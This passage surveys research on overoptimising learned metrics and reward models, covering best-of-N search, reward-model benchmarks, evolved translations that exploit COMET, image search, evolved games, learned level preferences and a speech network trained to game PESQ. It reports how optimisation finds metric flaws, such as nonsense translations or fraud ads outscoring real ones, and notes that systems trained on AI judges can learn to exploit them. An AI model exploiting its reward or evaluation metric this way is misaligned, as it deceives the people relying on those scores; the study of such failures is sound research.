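| Input to Tulu-3 | Pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Loss in correctness by N = 256 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.005 | −0.012 to 0.022 |
| Answer alone | 58% | 4 | 0.060 | 0.032 to 0.088 |
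| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.008 | −0.007 to 0.023 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | 16 | 0.010 | −0.014 to 0.034 |

The third row shows no clear loss, so removing the question was not enough to cause the failure. In the answer-only test, the software also passed the answer to the reward model as if a user had written it, and this unusual format may have caused the failure.

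Some of the loss may come from correct answers that the checking program counted as wrong because the final answer was not inside a marked box. In the failing test, correctness among the top 1% of answers by metric score was 3.1 percentage points below average, and boxes were 2.6 points less common than in the other answers.

On the grade-school problems, all eight combinations reached their best result by N = 32. Generating more answers, up to 256, produced no detectable improvement or decline.

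### Failures in programming

For a broader test, Gui and colleagues used a public collection called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It contains 32 answers to each prompt from each of four language models, on five tasks covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and following precise instructions. They tested 13 trained reward models on each task, giving 65 pairs of reward model and task, and added five pairs using a deliberately crude baseline that scores answers by verbosity.

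For each pair, they checked whether the top eighth of answers by metric score were correct less often than the average answer. Six of the 65 pairs with trained models failed this check, all of them in programming. Correctness was highest at N = 2 in two of the six and without any search in the other four. By N = 32, the six had lost between 0.04 and 0.17 in correctness, although the evidence for two of the smaller losses is weak. The crude baseline failed the check on all five tasks.

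Six failures in 65 is about 9%, but all six were on the programming task, where 13 reward models were tested. The wrong programs that these six models scored highly were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax and comments describing the function, but they contained fewer examples or tests. The models may have scored programs higher for looking professional, though these differences do not prove the cause.

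An ordinary accuracy check would have caught most of these failures. The six failing models ranked 39% to 54% of pairs correctly on programming answers, when guessing would give about 50%. Across all the trained models and tasks, low accuracy was almost as good as a measure based on the highest-scoring answers at predicting where a limit on N would help. In theory, a metric can be accurate overall and still fail on the highest-scoring answers, but in these data the metrics that failed on those answers were also poor overall.

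However, the check has to use the right generator. Eurus-7B was one of the failing models. The programs it scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, and 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku had. The other five failing models also improved results with some generators and worsened them with others.

Gui and colleagues' results are good evidence that moderate search against a trained reward model is often harmless on tasks with checkable answers. They do not contradict the declines that Gao and colleagues observed, partly because Gui and colleagues ran smaller searches. Their largest used N = 256 for mathematics and N = 32 for the public data, or about 4.5 and 2.5 nats, compared with 10 nats in Gao and colleagues' largest.

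### A metric learned from a small set of labels

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds metrics for new tasks where developers have fewer than 100 human ratings. A language model writes possible criteria for judging the task, and the system can add relevant metrics from a library of 48. It then uses regression to select a few of these and weight them to predict the ratings.

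On the three datasets large enough to test this, correlation with human ratings levelled off after about 80 labels, well short of perfect agreement. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, Kendall's coefficient ranged from 0.15 for code suggestions to 0.38 for product descriptions.

They also used such a metric as an optimisation target. The tasks came from the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent helps simulated customers. They split the 50 airline tasks into 25 for training and 25 for testing, and ran the agent eight times on each training task. The benchmark's own exact check labelled these 200 attempts, and the system produced three weighted criteria from them. An optimiser called GEPA, which improves an agent by rewriting its prompt, then searched for higher scores. These were the results after 2,000 attempts:

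| Optimisation target | Success on the 25 test tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Exact check | 0.68 ± 0.11 |
| Learned metric | 0.72 ± 0.06 |

The learned metric was a useful target, and the improvement over the original agent was statistically significant. The comparison with the exact check is much less certain. The difference of 0.04 equals one task in 25, and the ranges overlap. Those ranges come from five trials on the same tasks, so they do not measure how much results would vary on other tasks.

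The exact check supplied all the labels, so the experiment also did not test a metric built from 80 human ratings. Such a metric might be easier to exploit. Rewriting a prompt is also a fairly limited form of search and may find fewer of a metric's errors than training the agent would.

Ryan and colleagues separately tested whether their metrics detect bad output. They had a language model make outputs worse on purpose, and the metrics scored the worse version lower in 81% to 98% of cases. This check is useful, but a search selects outputs that score well despite their flaws, and deliberately damaged outputs are a poor sample of those.

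### Does offline accuracy predict results under search?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They found only weak evidence for this.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *RewardBench 2*. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They measured the accuracy of 113 reward models, then used each one to choose the best of 16 responses (best-of-16) on seven tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Across the models, the average benchmark score correlated with the average best-of-16 result at 0.87.

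The correlation is encouraging for choosing between reward models, but it does not show that any of them is safe to optimise. The 113 models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise the correlation. The figure also comes from a single value of N, so it cannot show whether results had begun to decline.

The reward models' benchmark accuracy predicted much less about the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a generator that initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models built from the same family as the generator and trained on similar prompts produced similarly good results across benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5. Those results were close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained by direct alignment.

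Reward models from another family, including some with top benchmark scores, did much worse, and several failed to improve the generator at all. The mismatch could be subtle, as some of these reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares its original base model with Tulu 3. Training on different prompts also lowered the results. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and reinforcement learning results poorly. One possible reason is that training can move a generator much further from its usual output than choosing among 16 answers does.

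These results probably understate overoptimisation. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best version of the generator saved during training, across several training settings. If quality peaked and then collapsed, the reported score would come from the peak. A developer who relies on the reward model alone would not know when to stop training.

The spread of a reward model's scores also matters in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes evidence that a more accurate reward model can train a generator less effectively if it scores all the generator's outputs nearly the same. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

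*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the generator trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy led to different results, and the strength of the correlation depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. The paper also concluded that accuracy alone may not reflect overoptimisation.

### Errors in the judge

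A model used as a stand-in judge can share the errors of the metric under test. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model and the small reward models all used the GPT-3 architecture, and the small ones learned from the gold model's labels. If the gold model overrates a confident tone, the small models will learn to do the same, and making answers more confident will raise both scores even if people find the answers no better. The measured decline would then come too late or look too small. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not transfer to real use because reward models correlate with one another.

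The gold model can also score answers too low. If it was trained mainly on ordinary answers, it may be unreliable on the unusual answers that a long search produces, and part of a fall in the gold score could come from its errors.

Newer studies often have the same weakness. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by the results of best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but a language model judges those results against written criteria. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a system trained on an AI judge's scores inherits the judge's blind spots and can learn to exploit them.

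Exact checks avoid this problem but measure something narrower. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer gives a lucky guess the same credit as sound reasoning. A program can test whether an agent can finish a Mario level, but no exact check exists for whether people enjoy playing it. Gui and colleagues' reassuring results all concern correctness or compliance with precise instructions, so they may not apply to metrics for fun, beauty or style.

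## What a second metric reveals about optimised output

Researchers usually score the results of a search with a held-out metric, one that did not guide the search, when there is no exact check and human ratings are too expensive. If the held-out scores rise along with the target metric's, the search has probably found real improvements. If they fall, the search may have exploited a flaw in the target metric.

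As with a stand-in judge, this works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. Suppose each metric's score is true quality plus a random error, and that quality and both errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1. If a search returns artefacts that score 2 points above average on the target metric, their quality is on average only 1 point above average. The score on the held-out metric depends on how strongly the two errors correlate:

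| Correlation between the errors | Gain on target metric | Gain on held-out metric | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With independent errors, the held-out metric gives the true gain. With a correlation of 0.5, it overstates the gain by half.

The correlation between the metrics does not show how much error they share. It is 0.75 in the middle row, but it would also be 0.75 if the errors were independent and quality had a variance of 3, in which case the held-out metric would be accurate.

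### Evolving translations against one metric

Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, applied this method to an evolutionary search. They trained a neural network to translate Czech into English and used it to produce 40 candidate translations for each of the first 150 sentences of a news test set. Half the candidates came from beam search, which looks for the most probable translations, and half from random sampling. For each sentence, fifty copies of each candidate made a population of 2,000, which went through 300 generations of selection, crossover and mutation. Each parent was the highest scorer in a random group of three, and mutations occasionally replaced, deleted or inserted a word or part of a word.

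A full run requires up to 600,000 scores per sentence. With the slowest combination of metrics, 150 sentences took five days on one graphics card, which is why the test set was so small.

The targets included BLEU and chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a reference translation. They also included two versions of COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. One version compares the translation with the original sentence and a human reference, while the other compares it only with the original. Jon and Bojar held out four other metrics. They trusted UniTE most, because it was the newest, agreed well with human ratings and came from a different team than COMET.

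### Two versions of COMET

Jon and Bojar then used the search to look for translations that scored well on the target metric and badly on UniTE. Mutations could insert any word from a large English word list, and metrics that need a human reference received one. A change in score counted if it was at least 0.001.

| Metric maximised | Sentences whose score on it rose | Of these, sentences whose UniTE score fell |
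|---|---|---|
| COMET without a reference | 148 | 142 |
| COMET with a reference | 128 | 57 |
| BLEU | 150 | 113 |

The initial translation of one Czech sentence was adequate: "Model was killed by chef." The search for a higher reference-free COMET score changed it to "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier". The COMET score rose from 0.28 to 0.64, while the UniTE score fell from 0.70 to −1.22. Jon and Bojar noticed that this version of COMET tends to give high scores to rare words, extra adjectives and added names, and low scores to punctuation.

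They also started the search from 40 versions of a fraudulent investment advertisement instead of translations. For 13 of the 150 sentences, the search found an advertisement that scored higher than the network's own translation, an error that is obvious without a second metric. For example, the translation "He's intimate" scored −0.07, while an advertisement for "top premier investment funds" scored 0.40.

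The two versions of COMET are the clearest test of whether correlation with human scores makes a metric safe to optimise. Earlier work had found that they correlate about equally well with human scores on well-formed translations, and Jon and Bojar used the same sentences, generator, search method and held-out metric, UniTE, for both. UniTE scores fell on 95% of all sentences when the search optimised one version and on 38% when it optimised the other, so the correlation was not enough to show that a metric is safe to optimise.

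The human reference may explain part of the gap. Optimising one version of COMET meant aiming for this correct translation, which isn't available when someone translates a new text. UniTE compares translations with the same reference, so both metrics may reward closeness to it.

Jon and Bojar therefore also ran the search without human references. They used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses the metric to score each candidate translation with the other candidates as references. With the full word list, the average UniTE score rose from 0.30 for unsearched translations to 0.34 after a search against the reference-based COMET, but fell to −0.33 after a search against the reference-free one. The contrast therefore remains without human references. However, the test was milder for the reference-based metric, because only 28% of the final translations in its search were new, compared with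 99% in the reference-free search.

### Choosing existing translations or evolving new ones

The same experiments compare evolution with reranking, which only selects the best of the 40 original candidates. These are the average UniTE scores when mutations could use words from the candidates and a Czech–English dictionary:

| Metric maximised | Human reference | Reranked | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
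| chrF | Yes | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| COMET with a reference | Yes | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| chrF | No | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| BLEU | No | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| COMET with a reference | No | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| COMET without a reference | No | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Sum of both COMETs and BLEU | No | 0.37 | 0.39 |

With every metric, reranking either raised the average UniTE score above the unsearched 0.30 or left it almost unchanged. This is probably because the network had generated all the candidates as translations of the sentence, so even reranking with a poor metric could rarely select nonsense. Evolution, by contrast, can build strings of words that the network would almost never generate.

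Optimising for the reference-free COMET raised its own average score from 0.24 to 0.38 with reranking and to 0.56 with evolution. The UniTE score rose from 0.30 to 0.33 with reranking but fell to 0.03 with evolution. This rise and fall resembles what Gao and colleagues found with reward models, but three points are too few to locate the peak.

The reference itself has the highest possible chrF score, so a perfect search would have ended with a good translation. The actual search instead assembled many of the right character sequences into bad translations, raising the average chrF score to 87 out of 100, compared with 65 for reranking. Optimising a metric can therefore produce bad output even when the highest-scoring output is good.

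When the search optimised BLEU without a human reference, only 8% of the final translations were new, so the table is weak evidence that BLEU is robust in that setting. Candidates were scored on their similarity to one another, which left little to gain from modifying them.

Combining metrics worked better. When Jon and Bojar maximised the sum of both COMET scores and BLEU, the UniTE score was higher than for the unsearched translation on 62% of sentences and lower on 35%. It was higher than for the translation chosen by reranking with the same sum on 43% of sentences, lower on 35% and unchanged on the rest.

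It's unclear whether evolution improved on reranking. Its gains in average UniTE score and on a newer version of COMET were statistically significant, but that version of COMET is closely related to two of the three metrics in the sum. The reranked translations scored higher on BLEURT, another neural metric, and on Cometinho, a smaller relative of COMET.

### Wrong numbers and names

A held-out metric is easier to interpret when it checks for one kind of mistake. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used a program to test whether the numbers in a translation matched those in the original. They generated 100 candidate translations for each of about 2,000 sentences, half from German to English and half from English to German, and used different metrics to choose one. In one translation chosen using COMET,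 the year a musician left a band was 1980 instead of 1970.

Every mismatch was checked by hand, since "3 pm" and "15:00" differ without either being an error. Real errors affected 4.4% of numbers when the output was chosen with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++ (a variant of chrF), 7.2% with the reference-based COMET from 2020, and 16.6% with a 2021 version.

To find out why, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to correct translations and measured how much each change lowered the 2020 version's score. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.04 on average, changing a person's name by 0.07 and changing an ordinary noun by 0.23. The difference remained when the metric compared translations with human references instead of other candidates.

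In an earlier test, COMET had mostly scored correct translations above copies with swapped numbers. The two results are compatible because when two translations differ only in a number, even a tiny penalty puts the correct one first. In a pool of 100, the candidates differ in many ways, so a translation with the wrong year can score highest because of a slightly better phrase elsewhere.

Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to repair the metric by retraining it on the original 640,000 examples plus about 61,000 with altered numbers or names and artificially lowered ratings. The retrained metric's correlation with human scores for whole translation systems stayed within 0.006 of the original on average, but searching with it produced translations with more accurate numbers. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the score for numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 for German to English and from 89.1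 to 90.2 for English to German. The correlation had therefore barely reflected a flaw that affected the search results. The repair was incomplete, because BLEU or chrF++ still did better in each direction, for both numbers and names.

Numbers matched most often in ordinary beam search output, which no metric had selected. A correlation study on such output would contain few mismatched numbers. The experiment covers one language pair and one family of neural metrics, so other metrics may have different weaknesses.

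### Images selected by one metric and scored by others

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. Some starting noise leads to better pictures than others, so a program can search for good noise without changing the model. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, did this with the FLUX.1-dev model on 200 prompts. Their search budget was enough for about 96 candidates per prompt. They scored the selected images with three metrics and with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which rated qualities such as accuracy and originality out of 100:

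| Search guided by | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Searching for a high Aesthetic Score lowered CLIPScore, and searching for a high CLIPScore lowered Aesthetic Score. Gemini's ratings rose in both cases. The aesthetic search would therefore appear to have made the images worse if CLIPScore were the only held-out metric, and better if Gemini were.

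Aesthetic Score and ImageReward could both be right, because they measure different things. Aesthetic Score ignores the prompt, so a search that optimises it can choose a beautiful image that leaves out something the user asked for. On a separate benchmark of whether images match their prompts, searching with Aesthetic Score lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while searching with ImageReward raised it to 0.74. A drop in a held-out metric can therefore reflect a trade-off between two qualities rather than an error in the target metric.

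The drops were small, about 2% for CLIPScore in the aesthetic search. Ma and colleagues say this is because their search leaves the generator unchanged, so every selected image is one it could have produced anyway. This fits the results for reranked translations.

A simpler experiment used images of fixed categories and selected those that a classifier most confidently assigned to the right category. As the search grew, the images became less varied. No score for a single image can reveal this, so detecting it requires a metric for the whole set, such as FID, which compares the statistics of many generated images with those of real photographs.

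More recent image searches show a similar pattern. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) compares searches guided by eight different metrics. Each search did best on its own target, but all beat unsearched output across the metrics. A search guided by all eight combined had the best average rank. In this experiment, held-out metrics supported the claim that search helps, but comparing the searches on one target metric would have favoured the search guided by it.

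*Flash-BoN* (2026) illustrates how, when ImageReward both selects an image and grades it, the image can score highly because of the metric's bias even if it doesn't satisfy the prompt. The paper recommends checking a representative sample by eye to see whether the metric's scores match the quality of the images.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives a similar example. An image optimised for HPSv3, a metric of human preference, scored well on visual quality but failed a checklist of details from the prompt. The checklist is part of the metric the paper proposes, so it is not a neutral test.

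### When the metrics share errors

Evaluating output with a different metric gives little protection if that metric resembles the one being optimised. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when the same or a related metric both shapes the output and evaluates it. They generated 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence and used COMET to choose among them by minimum Bayes risk decoding. Compared with the generator's ordinary output, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, and several other neural metrics also improved. But chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8, and BLEU and BLEURT fell too. The search could therefore seem to have succeeded or failed depending on which held-out metric was used.

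To separate interference from real improvement, Pombal and colleagues tested a change that involved no metric by replacing the 7-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one. COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When COMET was used to choose the translations, the share was about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences the direction of change was more favourable on COMET than on chrF. Translations with no change in chrF gained nearly 2 COMET points on average. Without interference, a gain of that size would normally mean that people preferred the new system about 95% of the time.

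Using BLEURT to choose the translations also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though by less. BLEURT and COMET scores correlate at 0.75 on individual translations, probably in part because the two metrics have similar training data and network designs. chrF might undervalue good paraphrases, so its disagreement with COMET would not by itself prove that COMET was wrong. But Pombal and colleagues found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

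Interference was milder when a metric only selected the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained four small translation models, one on randomly chosen examples and three on examples that different metrics had rated highly. Most metrics scored the models trained on selected data above the one trained on random data. But they ranked the three selections differently, and each tended to give the highest score to the model whose training data it or a related metric had selected. Held-out metrics may therefore be more reliable for deciding whether a search helps than for choosing between searches.

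Switching to another single metric did not solve the problem. Pombal and colleagues tested how well different metrics ranked a COMET-optimised system against its competitors in 11 language pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human rankings, COMET scored 0.828, three other neural metrics scored between 0.820 and 0.822, and chrF scored 0.596. Among the strongest systems, COMET scored 0.678 and the best alternative 0.652. A correction that used several other metrics to predict an undistorted COMET score reached 0.685 among these systems, but made almost no difference overall.

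Jon and Bojar's data contain a more extreme case of false reassurance. When they used dictionary words to evolve translations that scored higher on the reference-free COMET, the average UniTE score fell from 0.300 to 0.032, and BLEURT fell from 0.71 to 0.60. The 2021 version of COMET, which was also held out, barely changed, from 0.0399 to 0.0398, though its average was as low as 0.021 in other runs. A researcher who used it as the only held-out metric would have seen no damage. This same version let through the most wrong numbers in Amrhein and Sennrich's study.

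Jon and Bojar acknowledge that their held-out metrics are not strictly independent of the targets, and hope that using several reduces the problem. It did in this case, because UniTE and BLEURT exposed the failure, but it would not help with an error that all the metrics share.

A held-out metric can also exaggerate the damage. In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin deliberately degraded translations and compared metric scores with human judgements. BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET tended to penalise the degraded versions more than people did. They did not test UniTE, but it may have a similar bias on evolved translations.

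When two metrics disagree, both can be wrong. One of Jon and Bojar's Czech sentences describes a bike tour of Moravia. The initial translation said "Moray", and the search that optimised for reference-based COMET changed this to "Christiania". The COMET score rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while the UniTE score fell from 0.58 to 0.07. Both translations name the wrong place, so the COMET score should not have risen and the UniTE score should not have fallen so far.

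## What people said about output optimised for a metric

When two metrics give conflicting results for optimised output, only people can settle which is right. Researchers have asked people about evolved board games, evolved fighting games and speech from a network trained on a quality score. Players' judgements matched the metric's scores on the best of the board games. Players of the fighting games hardly noticed the balance that the search had been optimising, and listeners preferred the original noisy recordings to the optimised speech.

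### Board games invented by Ludi

In 2007, Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented two-player board games by recombining the rules of existing ones. It stores each game as a tree, with branches for the players, the board and the ways the game can end. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has two players, a three-by-three square board, and a win for three in a row. Crossover can combine one game's hexagonal cells with another game's board size, and mutation can make three in a row a loss instead of a win.

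Browne built the metric from players' preferences. The game reviewer Nathan, in *Cameron Browne's “Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games”*, describes the procedure in Browne's doctoral thesis:

1. Volunteers played pairs of games from a set of 79 existing ones and said which of the two they preferred.
2. Ludi played the same games against itself and calculated 57 measures, such as how long a game lasts and how uncertain the outcome remains towards the end.
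3. Browne kept the 17 measures that correlated best with the volunteers' preferences. He dropped one promising measure, of how well a game's positions work as puzzles, because it took too long to calculate.
4. Ludi evolved 1,389 new games and narrowed them down to 19.
5. Some of the same volunteers played the 19 games against the program, again in pairs, and said which they preferred.

The thesis abstract, reproduced in Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Cameron Browne*, reports that the measures correlated with players' rankings and that these correlations could guide a search for good new games.

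The correlation over the original 79 games is weak evidence, because Browne used the same games to choose the measures. Even if all 57 measures were independent of each other and unrelated to what people like, a score built from the 17 with the strongest correlations would correlate with preferences over those 79 games at about 0.6. This assumes the 17 measures are put on a common scale and added up, with the sign reversed for those that correlate negatively.

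The 19 new games are a much better test because they were not used to choose the measures. Ludi and the players both ranked a game called Ndengrod first. Yavalath, in which a player wins by making a line of four but loses by making a line of three first, came second with the players and fourth with Ludi. A random ranking would have had a 1 in 114 chance of matching the players' first choice and placing their second choice in the top four. That figure overstates the evidence because it was calculated for this particular match after the results were known.

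In the slide deck *Evolutionary Game Design*, Browne calls the overall correlation with player rankings good. With only 19 games, the estimate is imprecise. A correlation of 0.70, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.88.

The final test does not show whether evolution improved on the 79 originals, because the volunteers compared evolved games only with each other. Some evidence comes from outside the experiment. A Spanish publisher released Yavalath and Ndengrod, which it renamed Pentalath. In a 2012 prize entry, also called *Evolutionary Game Design*, Browne reported that Yavalath ranked 99th among more than 4,300 abstract games on BoardGameGeek, where players rate games.

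That ranking is impressive for an evolved game, but people who rate a game on such a site have usually chosen to play it. The publisher also advertised that a computer had designed the two games, which may have made them more interesting to some buyers. The ranking is for one of the best games Ludi produced, so it does not show how good a typical high-scoring game would be.

The metric also did only a small part of the selecting. A separate filter removed about 98% of the evolved games for serious flaws before Ludi scored the rest for quality. If the quality score was used only to choose among the remaining 19, the search pressure was that of best-of-19, or about 2 nats. Ludi is therefore good evidence that a metric based on people's preferences can help to choose among playable games, but not that the same metric would have remained reliable over thousands of generations of evolution.

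### Fighting games evolved for balance

In *Searching for Balanced 2D Brawler Games*, Shields, Mawhorter and colleagues (2022) optimised much harder for a metric that had less evidence to support it. Their program generates games in which two characters try to knock each other off the screen. It places up to ten platforms and sets 24 numbers for each character, such as its weight, its jump force and the direction its attack throws an opponent.

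A simple computer player controls both characters in a match, and a fitness function scores the game. The function adds points for damage and hits. It subtracts points if the match is much shorter or longer than 45 seconds, or if one character deals more damage or keeps more lives than the other. Shields and colleagues wrote the function by hand and report no check against players' ratings before the search.

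They ran the evolution three times with a population of 100 games, for 98 to 315 generations, and took one high-scoring game from each run. For comparison, they picked three games from a randomly generated set. Twenty-four people played all six games in pairs, without being told how each game had been made, and rated them on seven qualities, including balance, enjoyment and ease of control.

Shields and colleagues also calculated each game's fitness from the matches people played. They left out the terms for match length and damage dealt per life, because people play more slowly than the program and sometimes stop to joke or experiment.

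| Game | Generations | Fitness when the program played | Fitness when people played |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 315 | 109 | 88 |
| C | 98 | 129 | 146 |
| E | 224 | 122 | 65 |
| B | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| D | 0 | −10 | 21 |
| F | 0 | −10 | 13 |

The metric's improvement largely carried over to human play. All three evolved games scored well above all three random ones, and their matches lasted more than twice as long on average. Damage was also shared more evenly. The share of damage dealt by the player who did less, which can be at most 0.5, was 0.19 higher in the evolved games. But wins were not split more evenly between the two characters.

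Players' opinions changed much less. They rated the evolved games, as a group, significantly better on only one of the seven qualities, ease of control. The reported p-value, below 0.017, does not by itself show that this result meets the Bonferroni threshold of 0.007 for seven tests. Players did not rate the evolved games as significantly more balanced, although balance was the main purpose of the search.

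When asked for their favourite game, 63% of players named an evolved one. If 24 people had chosen at random, a result at least that favourable to the evolved games would occur about 15% of the time.

The study also had too few games to support a general claim about evolution. There are only 20 ways to divide six games into two groups of three. A test that treats each game as one data point therefore could not have produced a two-sided p-value below 0.10, no matter how many players took part, even if they had preferred every evolved game to every random one.

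Individual games differed significantly in perceived balance. Players found evolved game C well balanced and thought much the same of random game F, even though F's characters moved so fast and jumped so high that they were very hard to control. Search was therefore not needed to make a game feel balanced. Shields and colleagues think the advantage of search is that it combines several good qualities, which random generation rarely does.

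The computer player might have behaved differently from people, or the formula might have missed what people mean by balance. Calculating fitness from human matches helps to separate these two possible problems. In game C, people adopted almost the same tactic as the program, jumping over each other and attacking downwards, and fitness was high whether people or the program played. In game E, fitness fell from 122 to 65 when people played. Shields and colleagues observed that evolved games could become unpredictable and unbalanced when people did not discover the tactics the program used.

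The formula also had a flaw. Because it rewarded hits, evolution favoured attacks that kept the two characters close together. In many high-scoring games, an attack threw the opponent diagonally backwards, towards the attacker. Most players found this confusing, and some were knocked off the stage themselves after lining up what they thought was a winning hit. A designer who looked only at the number of hits would have considered this an improvement.

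Part of the problem may be that people disagree on what balance is. In random game B, one character's attack was behind and below its body, an obvious disadvantage. Yet one winner called a random game the most balanced so far. Shields and colleagues suspected that winning made players more generous, but found no significant difference between winners' and losers' ratings of balance.

They contrast their result with an earlier study by Isaksen, Gopstein and Nealen, which searched for one-button games of a chosen difficulty. That study used a computer player that made human-like mistakes, and people's judgements of difficulty broadly matched its predictions. The comparison suggests that a more realistic player helps, but a one-button game is also much easier to simulate than a fight between two people, and difficulty is easier to define than balance.

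### A learned preference with no people in it

Raal's (2023) research report at the University of the Witwatersrand, *Procedural Content Generation for Video Game Levels with Human Advice*, tested the procedure from the opening example of the Mario designer. However, code stood in for the human judge in every comparison between levels, and Raal leaves a study with people to future work.

The code preferred mazes with more black tiles, which are walls, around the border. In each comparison, it chose the maze with more of them. TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games, treated every maze as a player and turned its wins and losses into a rating. A regression model then learned to predict the rating from the maze's tiles, and evolution maximised a weighted sum:

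total fitness = 10 × solvability + 0.39 × predicted rating

Solvability is 1 if there is a path through the maze and 0 if there is not. Because the preference is an exact count, Raal could check whether optimising the predictor also increased what the code preferred. These are the approximate averages over 100 generations, out of 56 border tiles:

| Mazes compared | Comparisons needed | Black border tiles |
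|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 23 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 31 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 34 |

When evolution optimised only solvability, the average never exceeded 26. A predictor trained on 20 mazes was too inaccurate to help. With 200 or more, the search produced mazes that the code scored highly, and a longer run with 200 mazes reached about 35.

The procedure would be hard to repeat with people, as the second column shows. Every maze was compared with every other, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of mazes. Raal suggests a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs contestants with similar records and needs far fewer comparisons. The number of mazes compared was also the size of the evolving population, so the table does not isolate the effect of more training data.

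In the larger runs, the success reduced solvability, and with 1,000 mazes evolution no longer consistently produced solvable ones. The weights partly explain why. A solvable maze gets 10 points, and the predicted rating is multiplied by 0.39, so an unsolvable maze can win if its predicted rating is more than about 26 higher (10/0.39). TrueSkill gives a new contestant a rating of 25, and a predictor trained on many mazes can rate the best ones much higher. Raal found that any weight above 0.39 put too much emphasis on the preference.

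A similar experiment on Mario levels, in which the code favoured pipes in the bottom row, had a smaller effect. Levels are 114 tiles wide and had 12 to 16 pipes in that row on average without the learned preference. Optimising only the preference added about ten.

A preference based on the count of one type of tile is easy to learn, and the count means the same thing in an extreme level as in an ordinary one. People's enjoyment is probably harder to predict and may fall when there is too much of something they like. Raal's results show that the procedure can work when the preference is this simple, but not how players would rate its levels.

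### Speech trained to maximise a quality score

Speech enhancement removes background noise from a recording. Researchers usually evaluate it with PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), an algorithm that compares the processed recording with a clean one and predicts the average rating listeners would give. The International Telecommunication Union adopted PESQ as a standard for telephone systems in 2001. The union later withdrew it in favour of a successor, POLQA, but PESQ remained the usual choice in enhancement research.

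de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, tested what happens when PESQ is also the training target. They trained the same network, with about 30 million parameters, on the same recordings but with different objectives. One version minimised the squared difference between its output and the clean recording at each sample, a measure that does not model human hearing at all. Another, which they named the PESQetarian, maximised a close approximation of PESQ that allows the training algorithm to calculate how to change the network. These are the average scores:

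| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS | Speech recognition errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 | 8.5% |

The output scored 3.82 on PESQ, which would have counted as state of the art on this widely used test set. But it scored worse than the noisy original on POLQA and on DNSMOS, a quality metric that does not need a clean recording for comparison.

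Ten audio experts then listened to ten recordings in each version, without knowing which was which, and rated them from 0 to 100. They rated the output of the network trained on squared error above the noisy original, and the PESQetarian's output worst of all, probably because it added high-pitched sounds. The optimisation had nearly doubled the metric's score but made the recordings worse to listen to than the noisy originals.

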